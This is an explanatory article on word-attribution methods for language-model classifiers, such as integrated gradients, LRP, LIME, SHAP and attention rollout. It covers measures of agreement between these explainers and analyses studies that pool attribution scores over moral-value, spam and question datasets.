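# Do explanation methods for language models agree with each other and with people?

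## How explainers score words, and how two sets of scores are compared

An explanation method, or explainer, scores each word of an input for its part in a language model's prediction. When a classifier labels a film review as positive, for instance, an explainer gives every word of the review a number, and software usually shows larger numbers as deeper shades of colour. Researchers also call these numbers attributions, importance scores or salience scores. The best-known explainers are LIME and SHAP, which in their basic forms remove words and record how the output changes. Others use derivatives of the output or the attention weights inside the model.

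*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes a content moderator who handles an appeal after a model has removed a social media post as misinformation. Word scores let the moderator start with the highlighted words instead of searching the entire post for the offending claim. This helps only if those words are the ones that influenced the model, which is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of which words a large neural network used. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence by comparing different explainers' scores for the same prediction, and by comparing the scores with the words that people consider important. Either comparison requires knowing exactly what each explainer's scores mean and how a measure of agreement turns two lists of scores into one number.

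### A classifier, a review and an explanation

Most research on the subject uses text classifiers, models that output a label rather than more text. Researchers typically start from a pre-trained model such as BERT, which Google trained on large amounts of text, and fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples. Neely and colleagues did this with DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT. The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A stack of layers then mixes information between the tokens. The output layer computes the label from the final representation of a special classification token placed before the text.

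*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), uses the film review "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as an example. The line comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, and the survey's example model gives it a 0.91 probability of being positive. An explainer gives each token a score for that prediction, so this review gets eight scores if the possessive ending counts as a separate token. When a tokenizer splits a word such as "unpredictable" into pieces, researchers add up or average the scores of the pieces to get one score for the word.

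Here x is the review, xᵢ is the embedding of its i-th token, n is the number of tokens, and f(x) is the output to explain. f(x) is always a single number for a single class. It may be the probability of the predicted class or the logit, which is the unbounded score that the model converts into a probability.

An explanation of this kind is local, meaning it concerns one prediction on one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model in general but very little in a particular case, or the reverse. A high score for "best" in this review therefore does not show that the word is important to the classifier in general.

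The explanation is also post-hoc, which means that the explainer works on a trained model without changing it. An intrinsic explanation, by contrast, comes from a model designed to be interpretable. Attention has been classified both ways. Madsen and colleagues list it as intrinsic because the attention weights are part of the model's architecture. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduces two ways of adding up attention over the layers and presents them as post-hoc, since both need only the attention weights of a trained model.

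Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used; Madsen and colleagues also call it functional groundedness. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what people find convincing or relevant. An explanation can have one quality without the other. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a classifier for newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism that relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. A faithful explanation would list those words and look absurd, while one that listed "God" and "belief" would look sensible but mislead readers about the model. Agreement between explainers does not guarantee faithfulness, since two explainers can produce identical scores that misrepresent the model.

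### Gradient methods

The simplest explainer computes the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input. It measures how fast f(x) changes when a token's embedding moves by a very small amount:

gradient score of token i = ‖∂f(x)/∂xᵢ‖

The derivative for one token is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the embedding. The double bars stand for a norm, such as the Euclidean length, which reduces the list to a single score. A large score means that the output is sensitive to the token, but because the norm discards direction, the score doesn't show whether the token pushes the output up or down.

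A common extension multiplies the derivative by the embedding:

gradient × input score of token i = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The dot product multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by the output's derivative with respect to that coordinate, then adds up the products. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the result is exactly what each input adds to the sum. A neural network is not linear, so the score estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

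The slope often changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a two-input network, which is easy to adapt to text. Suppose either of two positive words is enough for the full positive score, and adding the other changes nothing: f = min(1, w₁ + w₂), where w is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. With both words present, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A tiny change to either w leaves the output at 1, so the derivative is 0 and both gradient scores are 0 for each word, even though the output would be 0 without the two words.

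Integrated gradients avoid this by measuring the slope at many points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the method by means of a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the derivative along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

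α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the review. The formula gives a score for each coordinate of the embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages them and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring this approximation within 5% of the true integral.

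For text they recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No sentence has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so that zero is the natural limit of unimportance. Neely and colleagues instead used the padding token, the filler with which software brings texts to equal length. The baseline is part of the meaning of the score, because the method explains a difference:

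IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the example model gave a row of padding tokens a probability of 0.50, the eight scores for the comedy review would add up to 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. In the model with two interchangeable words, the output rises along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) until α = 0.5, then stays flat. Each word gets 0.5 from the rising part and 0 from the flat part, so the two scores add up to the full difference of 1.

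Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness but give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from four alternative sets of axioms.

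### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it arrives at the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for images, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to text classifiers. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. One common version, the ε-rule, appears in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*:

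Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (Zⱼ + ε · sign(Zⱼ)), where Zⱼ = Σₖ zₖⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the higher layer, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the lower layer contributes to neuron j's input, and Zⱼ is the total of those contributions. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Relevance is conserved apart from the effect of ε, so the values in each layer, including the input layer, add up to the output score. Shrikumar and colleagues cite proofs that the original LRP rules, without a stabilising constant, equal gradient × input up to a scaling factor.

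DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also works backwards but distributes a difference. The researcher chooses a reference input, comparable to the baseline of integrated gradients, and runs it through the network to record every neuron's reference activation. The contributions C of the inputs must then add up to the change in the output:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = f(x) − f(reference)

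The method divides up the change using multipliers instead of derivatives. For a neuron with one input, the multiplier is the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, Δy/Δx. A chain rule combines the multipliers of successive layers, as backpropagation combines derivatives, so the method needs only one backward pass.

The effect is easiest to see in a neuron with a threshold, such as one that outputs 0 for any input x up to 10 and x − 10 above that. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1. Gradient × input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the neuron's constant term. DeepLIFT, with a reference input of 0, assigns 0.1 to the input. For the two interchangeable words, DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to each.

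### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out does not look inside the model. It removes a token, runs the classifier again and records the drop:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A review of eight tokens needs nine runs, one for the full text and one for each version with a token removed. If removing "best" lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.71, its score is 0.20. Removing a token can leave an odd sentence, so some researchers replace it with a placeholder. Abnar and Zuidema's version, called blank-out, replaces each token in turn with the model's marker for unknown words and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class.

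A leave-one-out score measures only the effect of removing one word while all the others stay in place. If two positive words are interchangeable, removing either one doesn't change the model's output, so both get a score of 0.

### LIME: a linear model of masked copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues describe for any classifier, removes many combinations of words from a text and fits a simple model to the results. It first represents a review as a list with a 1 for each word. It then makes many copies of the list, each time choosing at random how many words to keep and then which ones, and changes the 1s for the other words to 0s. The words marked 0 are left out of the text, and the classifier returns a probability for each masked version.

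Copies that resemble the original count for more. Their weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the original and the copy, which for text is the cosine distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. For the review of eight tokens and an illustrative σ of 0.25, a copy with seven tokens left has a weight of 0.94, one with four tokens left has 0.25, and one with a single token left has about 0.001.

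In the last step the program fits a linear model to the weighted copies:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 otherwise. The program chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². The coefficient φᵢ is the score of word i, which is how much the word's presence raises the output according to the linear model that best imitates the classifier near this review. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term local fidelity for the requirement that g behave like f near the review, and they warn that no linear model can meet it if the classifier is strongly non-linear even there.

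They also limit the explanation to K words to keep it readable. They select these words with the lasso, a regression technique that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then compute the words' scores with an ordinary least-squares fit. The remaining words get no score, so they are tied at the bottom of any ranking.

The scores LIME gives the two interchangeable words depend on how it weights the copies of the text. The four possible copies contain both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. If all four count equally, the fit gives each word a score of 0.5. As the weight of the copy with neither word shrinks, both scores fall towards 0, which is the score leave-one-out gives.

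The amount of computation depends on the number of masked copies. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 for each prediction. A text of eight tokens has only 256 different masked versions, but one of 20 tokens has more than a million. A random sample covers a small part of these, so two runs can give somewhat different scores.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theory offers a way to divide a joint result among several players. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The words are the players and the output is the result. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in a set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

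φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The last bracket is the change in output when word i joins the words in S. If the words arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output that a word causes when it arrives, over all possible orders.

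Two interchangeable positive words can be added in two orders. In either order, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee consider all explainers whose scores form a linear model of the type that LIME fits. They prove that only Shapley values have three properties together:

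- Local accuracy: the scores, plus a base value for the input with no words present, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem assumes v is given, but text models have no obvious v because they have no setting for "word not present". Lundberg and Lee define v as the model's expected output when only the words in S are known. Software approximates that expectation, usually by replacing the missing words with mask tokens or reference values. The number of sets doubles with every word, so the calculation needs a further shortcut. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact values at about 20 features.

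Several approximations therefore share the name SHAP. Kernel SHAP samples masked copies and fits a linear model, exactly as LIME does, but with other weights:

π(z) = (n − 1)/(C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

Here s is the number of words that a copy keeps, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. In a text of eight words, a copy that keeps one or seven words has a weight of 0.125, and a copy that keeps four has a weight of 0.006. LIME's weights fall steadily as more words are removed. Kernel SHAP's weights are highest for copies that keep almost none or almost all of the words, which show the effect of a word almost alone or of its absence from an almost complete text. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit uses Kernel SHAP's weights, includes all possible copies and has no penalty on the number of words. LIME's weights, which Ribeiro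 and colleagues chose by judgement, do not have this property.

Deep SHAP is faster. It passes multipliers back through the network, as DeepLIFT does, and averages over reference inputs. Grad-SHAP adapts integrated gradients in a similar way. It draws reference inputs at random from the data, picks random points on the lines between them and the input, and averages the gradient at each point multiplied by the distance between the reference and the input. A fourth variant, Partition SHAP, treats groups of neighbouring tokens as single players, which reduces the number of model runs. The result of comparing SHAP with another method can therefore depend on which variant the researcher used.

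### Attention as a score

The attention weights in BERT and similar models look like a ready-made explanation. In every layer, the model computes a new representation of each token as a weighted average over all tokens. The weights are never negative and add up to 1 for each token. Each layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights. The raw attention method takes the weights used to compute the classification token's new representation in the last layer, averages them over the heads and uses the results as word scores. If "best" gets a weight of 0.2, a fifth of the weighted average comes from the position of "best".

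The position of "best" is not the word "best", however. By the last layer, each representation has already absorbed information from its neighbours. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. It first accounts for the residual connections, by which each layer adds its input to its output, so that a token also carries over its own previous representation. With W for the table of attention weights in a layer and I for the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself, the adjusted table is

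A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies the adjusted tables of all layers. For a six-layer model, like the one in their main experiment, the product is A₆ × A₅ × A₄ × A₃ × A₂ × A₁. The word scores are in the classification token's row of this product.

The multiplication adds up the strengths of all the routes from the classification token down to an input token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights on its links. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this for a short sequence. For example, in a model with two identical layers and a one-word text, the classification token might give 0.6 of its attention to the word and 0.4 to itself, while the word gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the classification token. After the adjustment, these weights are 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. One route reaches the word in the upper layer and stays there, with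 strength 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The other stays at the classification token in the upper layer and reaches the word in the lower layer, with strength 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The rollout score is their sum, 0.48, compared with a raw attention of 0.6.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from the classification token to each word. Layer-wise attention tracing, from *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020), also combines the weights of all self-attention layers into one score for each input token. The paper uses it to test whether emotionally strong words receive more attention than neutral ones.

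None of these scores depends on which class the researcher wants to explain. The attention weights for the comedy review, for example, are the same for "positive" as for "negative".

### Which scores can be negative

A negative score marks a word that counts against the class in question. Whether an explainer can express this depends on its formula.

| Explainer | What a score of 0.2 for "best" means | Negative scores? |
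|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Euclidean norm) | A tiny step of size d in the embedding changes the output by at most 0.2 × d | No |
| Gradient × input | At the present slope, the output would fall by 0.2 if the embedding shrank to zero | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | "best" accounts for 0.2 of the difference from the baseline output | Yes |
| LRP | 0.2 of the output score arrives at "best" | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 0.2 of the difference from the reference output arrives at "best" | Yes |
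| Leave-one-out | The output is 0.2 lower without "best" | Yes, unless the researcher takes the absolute change |
| LIME | In the local linear model, "best" adds 0.2 | Yes |
| SHAP | "best" raises the output by 0.2 on average when it joins the other words | Yes |
| Raw attention, rollout, layer-wise attention tracing | "best" gets a weight of 0.2, in the last layer or over all layers | No |

The difference between signed and unsigned scores affects how words are ranked. Another review in Madsen and colleagues' survey is "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which their example model wrongly classifies as positive. Suppose an explainer gives these scores for the positive class: "handsome" 0.30, "but" −0.10, "unfulfilling" −0.50, "suspense" 0.05 and "drama" 0.02. "Unfulfilling" ranks last by signed score but first by magnitude. Attention scores don't indicate whether a word counts for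 or against the class, so comparing them with signed scores can show a disagreement that is only a difference of convention. Two signed explainers must also score the same class, because in a two-class model the scores for "negative" are typically the scores for "positive" with the sign reversed.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers mostly compare two sets of scores by their values, by how they rank all the words, or by which words score highest.

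Pearson correlation uses the values. For scores a₁ to aₙ from one explainer and b₁ to bₙ from the other, with means ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)/√(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when one set of scores is an increasing straight-line function of the other. A difference in scale between, say, LIME coefficients and attention weights therefore doesn't affect r, but a single large score can change it a lot. If one explainer gives four words the scores 10, 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 10, 3, 2 and 1, r is 0.92, even though the explainers rank the last three words in opposite order.

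Kendall's tau uses only the order. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both explainers put the same one higher. Such a pair is concordant; if the explainers put different words higher, the pair is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D)/(n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. For the four words above it is 0, because three pairs are concordant and three are discordant. Pairs with tied scores, such as the zeros LIME produces, are neither, and variants of the formula correct for them. The treatment of signs can matter a lot. Ranking the words of "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" by signed score and by magnitude gives two rankings with a tau of −0.2, even though the scores come from the same explainer.

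Spearman's rho, another rank correlation, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A word that moves ten places between the two rankings lowers rho much more than a word that moves one place.

Top-k agreement ignores everything below a cut-off. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, who use the name feature agreement, define it as the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common:

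top-k agreement = (number of words in both top-k sets)/k

They select the top k words by magnitude, so a strongly negative word can be among them. They also define three stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Suppose one explainer's top three words for the comedy review are "best", "unpredictable" and "comedy", all positive, and the other's are "unpredictable" and "best", both positive, then "comedy", negative. The top-3 agreement is 3/3. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only "comedy" has the same rank in both lists, and sign agreement is 2/3 because "comedy" has opposite signs. Signed rank agreement is 0 because no word matches in both rank and sign.

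Measures of the whole order and measures of the top can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of explanations. Take a sentence of 12 tokens. Two explainers pick the same top three in the same order and put the other nine in exactly reversed order. Top-3 agreement is 1.0, and so is rank agreement. For tau there are 66 pairs to check. The three pairs within the top three are concordant, and so are the 3 × 9 = 27 pairs that combine a top word with a lower one, which makes 30. The 36 pairs among the other nine tokens are discordant. Hence

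τ = (30 − 36)/66 = −0.09

Someone who looks only at the three highlighted words would find the two explanations identical, but tau is slightly below 0, the value expected for unrelated rankings. Spearman's rho for the same rankings is 0.16, so the two rank correlations differ in sign. Tau can also be high when the top-3 agreement is 0. For example, if the second explainer keeps the first one's order but moves tokens four to six ahead of tokens one to three, only nine pairs are discordant and tau is 0.73.

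The right way to compare scores depends on how they will be used. Tau gives a swap between the eleventh and twelfth words the same weight as a swap between the first and second, and in many sentences the lower-ranked words are ones like "the" and "of", whose scores hardly differ. Their order doesn't matter to someone who wants only a few highlighted words, but it can matter to someone who uses every score, for instance to check that a particular word had no influence.

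The measures also have different chance levels. For unrelated scores, Pearson correlation and both rank correlations average 0, while top-k agreement averages k/n, where n is the number of tokens. Two random top-three lists share 25% of their words on average for a 12-token text, 37.5% for the eight-token comedy review and about 1% for a 240-token review. A top-3 agreement of 0.4 is therefore close to chance for a short sentence and far above it for a long one. Rank agreement has a lower chance level of 1/n, or about 8% for 12 tokens, because a word must also have the same rank in both lists.

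All these measures apply to one text at a time. To describe a dataset, Neely and colleagues compute tau for every text and report the mean. The mean can be near zero because the explainers' rankings are unrelated on every text, or because they agree closely on half of the texts and are nearly opposite on the rest.

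## Scores pooled over whole datasets: seven explainers on moral and spam classification

Researchers can pool each explainer's scores over a whole dataset and compare the pooled scores once, instead of comparing two explainers on every text and averaging the results. *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) did this with seven explainers on tweets about moral issues, and also compared the pooled scores with dictionaries of moral words. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to spam messages and questions, and used the pooled scores to build rule-based imitations of the classifiers.

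They pool the scores because they expect explainers to differ somewhat on a single text, since each works differently. They argue that reliable explainers should give similar scores over many texts, because all of them explain the same model, which always relies on the same concepts. If the pooled scores don't correlate, at least one explainer must be unreliable.

### The texts and the classifiers

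The tweets come from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains 35,108 tweets in seven collections. Most concern a particular event or movement, such as the Baltimore protests or Hurricane Sandy. Several annotators labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided the final labels. A tweet can have one or more of eleven labels: care, harm, fairness, cheating, loyalty, betrayal, authority, subversion, purity, degradation and non-moral. Agiollo and colleagues chose this corpus as a difficult case because readers often disagree about moral values.

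In 2024 they added two easy datasets, one of text messages and one of YouTube comments, in which the classifier detects spam. They also added TREC, a collection of questions in six classes, such as those about a person or a place. They left out the hate speech collection and the combined corpus.

| Dataset | Texts | Macro F1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 5,574 | 98.7% | 2024 |
| YouTube comment spam | 2,403 | 95.8% | 2024 |
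| TREC questions | 4,965 | 97.2% | 2024 |
| All Lives Matter | 4,424 | 63.0% | both |
| Black Lives Matter | 5,257 | 82.6% | both |
| Baltimore protests | 5,593 | 64.5% | both |
| 2016 presidential election | 5,358 | 63.1% | both |
| MeToo | 4,891 | 52.2% | both |
| Hurricane Sandy | 4,591 | 56.9% | both |
| Hate speech and offensive language | about 5,000 (by subtraction) | 88.1% | 2023 |
| All seven tweet collections | 35,108 | 69.1% | 2023 |

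F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro F1 is its average over the labels. A perfect classifier would reach 100%.

Agiollo and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-base classifier for each dataset on 70% of the texts and kept the remaining 30% for testing. They ran the explainers only on the test texts, because a model may have memorised details of its training texts, which could distort the explanations.

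The seven explainers are the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), layer-wise attention tracing, LIME and SHAP. LIME removed some words and replaced others. Agiollo and colleagues used a version of SHAP that supports models like BERT.

### From word scores to one correlation

Each explainer first scores the words of every test text for a label, such as fairness. A program then replaces the words with their lemmas, so different forms of a word share one pooled score. Agiollo and colleagues give the example of "hate" and "hateful", although most dictionaries list these as two lemmas.

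They pool the scores of each lemma in four ways. Suppose "justice" occurs in two tweets, and an explainer gives it 0.6 in one and −0.2 in the other:

| Pooling | Calculation | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Absolute sum | 0.6 + 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | (0.6 − 0.2)/2 | 0.2 |
| Absolute average | (0.6 + 0.2)/2 | 0.4 |

The result is one list of lemma scores for each explainer and label. The program rescales each list so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1, then computes the Pearson correlation between two explainers' lists for the same label. With M labels, the final figure for the two explainers is the average

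C = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)/M

where r₁ is the correlation for the first label, and so on. Rescaling has no effect on C, because Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale.

### Which explainers agree

With average pooling, most pairs of explainers had little or no correlation on every dataset. LIME and SHAP did not correlate, although both work by changing the input and observing the output. Gradient × input and integrated gradients had little or no correlation, although both use derivatives. Agiollo and colleagues got similar results with Spearman correlation and a simple distance between the lists.

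The main exception was the gradient, gradient × input and LRP, which had moderate to high correlations with each other. Agiollo and colleagues attribute this to the three methods' shared reliance on the gradient. Some versions of LRP amount to a rescaled gradient × input, so agreement between those two is weak evidence that either is right.

The explainers disagreed even about the SMS spam classifier, whose F1 is almost 99%. This suggests that their disagreement about moral classification in the 2023 study wasn't only due to subjective labels, or to a classifier that, with an F1 of 52%, may have learned no clear pattern for an explainer to find. In the text message on which they agreed least, SHAP gave the highest score to "anti", the gradient to "invest" and LRP to "in". Even in the message on which they agreed most, SHAP and LIME gave every token a score close to zero, while most of the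 others did not.

But averaging over labels can hide agreement in data with only two classes. Signed scores typically change sign between "spam" and "legitimate", but attention scores don't. If attention tracing and LIME had a correlation of 0.6 for "spam", they would have −0.6 for "legitimate", and C would be 0. The correlations cancel in this way if the explainers score both classes on every message, but Agiollo and colleagues say only that an explainer may return scores for one label or for all of them. Cancellation can't explain the lack of correlation between LIME and SHAP, since both are signed and their scores would change sign together.

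### Why sums correlate more than averages

However, when Agiollo and colleagues add up the scores instead of averaging them, the sums from different explainers correlate strongly on the All Lives Matter tweets. They consider this correlation misleading because a sum depends on how often a lemma occurs. A lemma with little influence that appears 5,000 times can have a higher total than a very influential one that appears ten times.

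The sum is the average multiplied by the number of occurrences, and that number is the same for every explainer. An invented example with four lemmas shows how much this can matter:

| Lemma | Occurrences | Average, explainer A | Average, explainer B | Sum, A | Sum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | 20 |
| people | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 |
| justice | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |
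| murder | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 4 |

The correlation between the two explainers is 0.09 for average scores and 0.89 for summed scores. The explainers differ on which word matters most, but "the" dominates both lists of sums.

For signed scores, this works only if the scores of frequent words don't cancel out. Agiollo and colleagues note that explainers generally give far more weight to positive scores than to negative ones, so the totals of frequent words would tend to grow. Part of the strong correlation may still reflect real agreement about common words. Correlating each explainer's sums with the plain word counts would help separate the two effects, but neither study reports doing this.

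Both studies print the average as

J(l) = (1/N) × Σ j(l, xᵢ), with i running from 1 to N

where j(l, xᵢ) is the score of lemma l in text xᵢ. Taken literally, N is the number of texts and therefore the same for every lemma. Dividing all the sums by the same number would leave every Pearson correlation unchanged, so sums and averages would have identical correlations. Since Agiollo and colleagues found very different ones, the divisor in their calculations must vary from lemma to lemma. A lemma's own number of occurrences fits their stated aim, which is to stop frequent lemmas from getting inflated scores.

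Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, state this divisor for pooled SHAP scores. They add up a word's absolute scores and multiply the total by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary sum. A weight of 1/n, where n is the number of times the word occurs, gives the average and so removes the effect of frequency. In their example, "tasty" scores 0.73 and 1.29 in two places, so its average is 1.01.

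### Why absolute values raise the correlation

Taking absolute values also makes the explainers look more alike. Suppose one explainer gives three lemmas the scores 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The signed scores have a correlation of −0.97, because the explainers disagree about the direction of the two strongest lemmas. The absolute scores are identical, so their correlation is 1.

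Using absolute values may not matter to someone who only wants to know which words influenced the classifier, and it makes signed explainers more comparable with attention tracing, which has no negative scores. But a correlation of 1 would mislead someone who wants to know whether "obey" counted for or against a label.

Agiollo and colleagues explain the increase by saying that taking absolute values shrinks the differences between positive and negative scores. They also say that negative scores are mostly negligible. These claims are hard to reconcile, because taking absolute values changes very little if few negative scores are large. The increase suggests that at least some explainers produce negative scores large enough to matter.

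### Rare words and the choice of pooling rule

Averaging removes the advantage of frequent lemmas but makes the scores of rare ones unreliable. If an explainer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a single occurrence, averaging over 100 independent occurrences reduces it to 0.02, but for a lemma that occurs once it stays at 0.2. The All Lives Matter test set has only about 1,300 tweets, and in collections of that size roughly half of the distinct words typically occur just once. Pearson correlation counts each lemma as one data point, however often it occurs, so many of the pooled scores being compared may come from a single word in a single tweet.

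*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes the same dilemma. Summing noisy scores favours common words such as "the", while averaging them over a word's occurrences favours rare words. The paper uses Anchor, an explainer that tests whether the classifier keeps its decision when one token stays in place and others change. A token that passes this test often enough is an anchor. With averaging, a word that occurs only once and is an anchor there gets the highest possible score.

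Their alternative compares a word's share of all anchors, a, with its share of all other tokens, b:

q = a/α − (1/α − 1) × b

Here α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. If α is 0.5, the formula becomes 2a − b. Suppose "the" makes up 2% of the anchors and 6% of the other tokens, while "Christmas" makes up 1% and 0.1%. A sum ranks "the" higher because it is an anchor more often. The new formula gives "the" −0.02 and "Christmas" 0.019. A word has to be an anchor fairly often to get a high score, so a single chance occurrence isn't enough. On product reviews labeled for spam, Mor and colleagues found that removing the top words chosen by this formula lowered the classifier's probability more than removing those chosen by sum or average.

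A single extreme score can also distort the pooled total. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) points out that a phrase with a very high SHAP score in one text can have a higher total than phrases that matter in many texts. The paper proposes pooling the phrases' ranks instead of their scores, which limits this distortion.

The choice of pooling rule can matter more than the choice of explainer. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) compares pooled scores for a model that predicts research impact from abstracts. The test removes words in order of their pooled scores and measures how much the predictions change, with higher values for a better ordering. Averaged LIME scores reached 0.48, averaged absolute SHAP scores reached 0.33, and LIME scores pooled another way reached 0.26. Agiollo and colleagues rightly use the same pooling rule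 for every explainer they compare, but a different rule could still produce a different pattern of agreement.

### No explainer was compared with itself

Neither study reports running the same explainer twice on the same texts, or repeating the comparison with a BERT model trained from another random starting point. This matters most for LIME, which uses a random sample of altered texts and, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), has documented instability across repeated runs. An explainer's correlation with itself limits how strongly we can expect it to correlate with other explainers. A pooled correlation near 0 between LIME and SHAP would be strong evidence that the methods differ if two runs of LIME had a correlation of 0.95, but weak evidence if they had a correlation of only 0.3.

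Random sampling can't explain all the disagreement. The formulas for gradient × input and integrated gradients contain no random step once the baseline is fixed, yet these two hardly correlated either.

### Should pooled scores converge?

Pooling over many texts reduces random error, but it doesn't remove differences in what the explainers measure. When a text contains two interchangeable positive words, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0 and SHAP gives each 0.5. Averaging over a thousand such texts doesn't change these scores, and both are correct by their own definitions.

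The same applies to the explainers in these studies. There is no mathematical reason, for example, for average gradients and average integrated gradients to converge as the number of texts grows. Agiollo and colleagues suggest that some explainers may be unreliable, or that each may reveal a different part of the model's reasoning. The second possibility undermines their premise that a lack of correlation makes at least one explainer unreliable.

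The results show that the choice of explainer matters in practice. Someone who uses pooled LIME scores to list the words a spam classifier relies on should expect a different list from SHAP. If both lists are labeled "the most important words", at least one is misleading without an explanation of what its scores measure.

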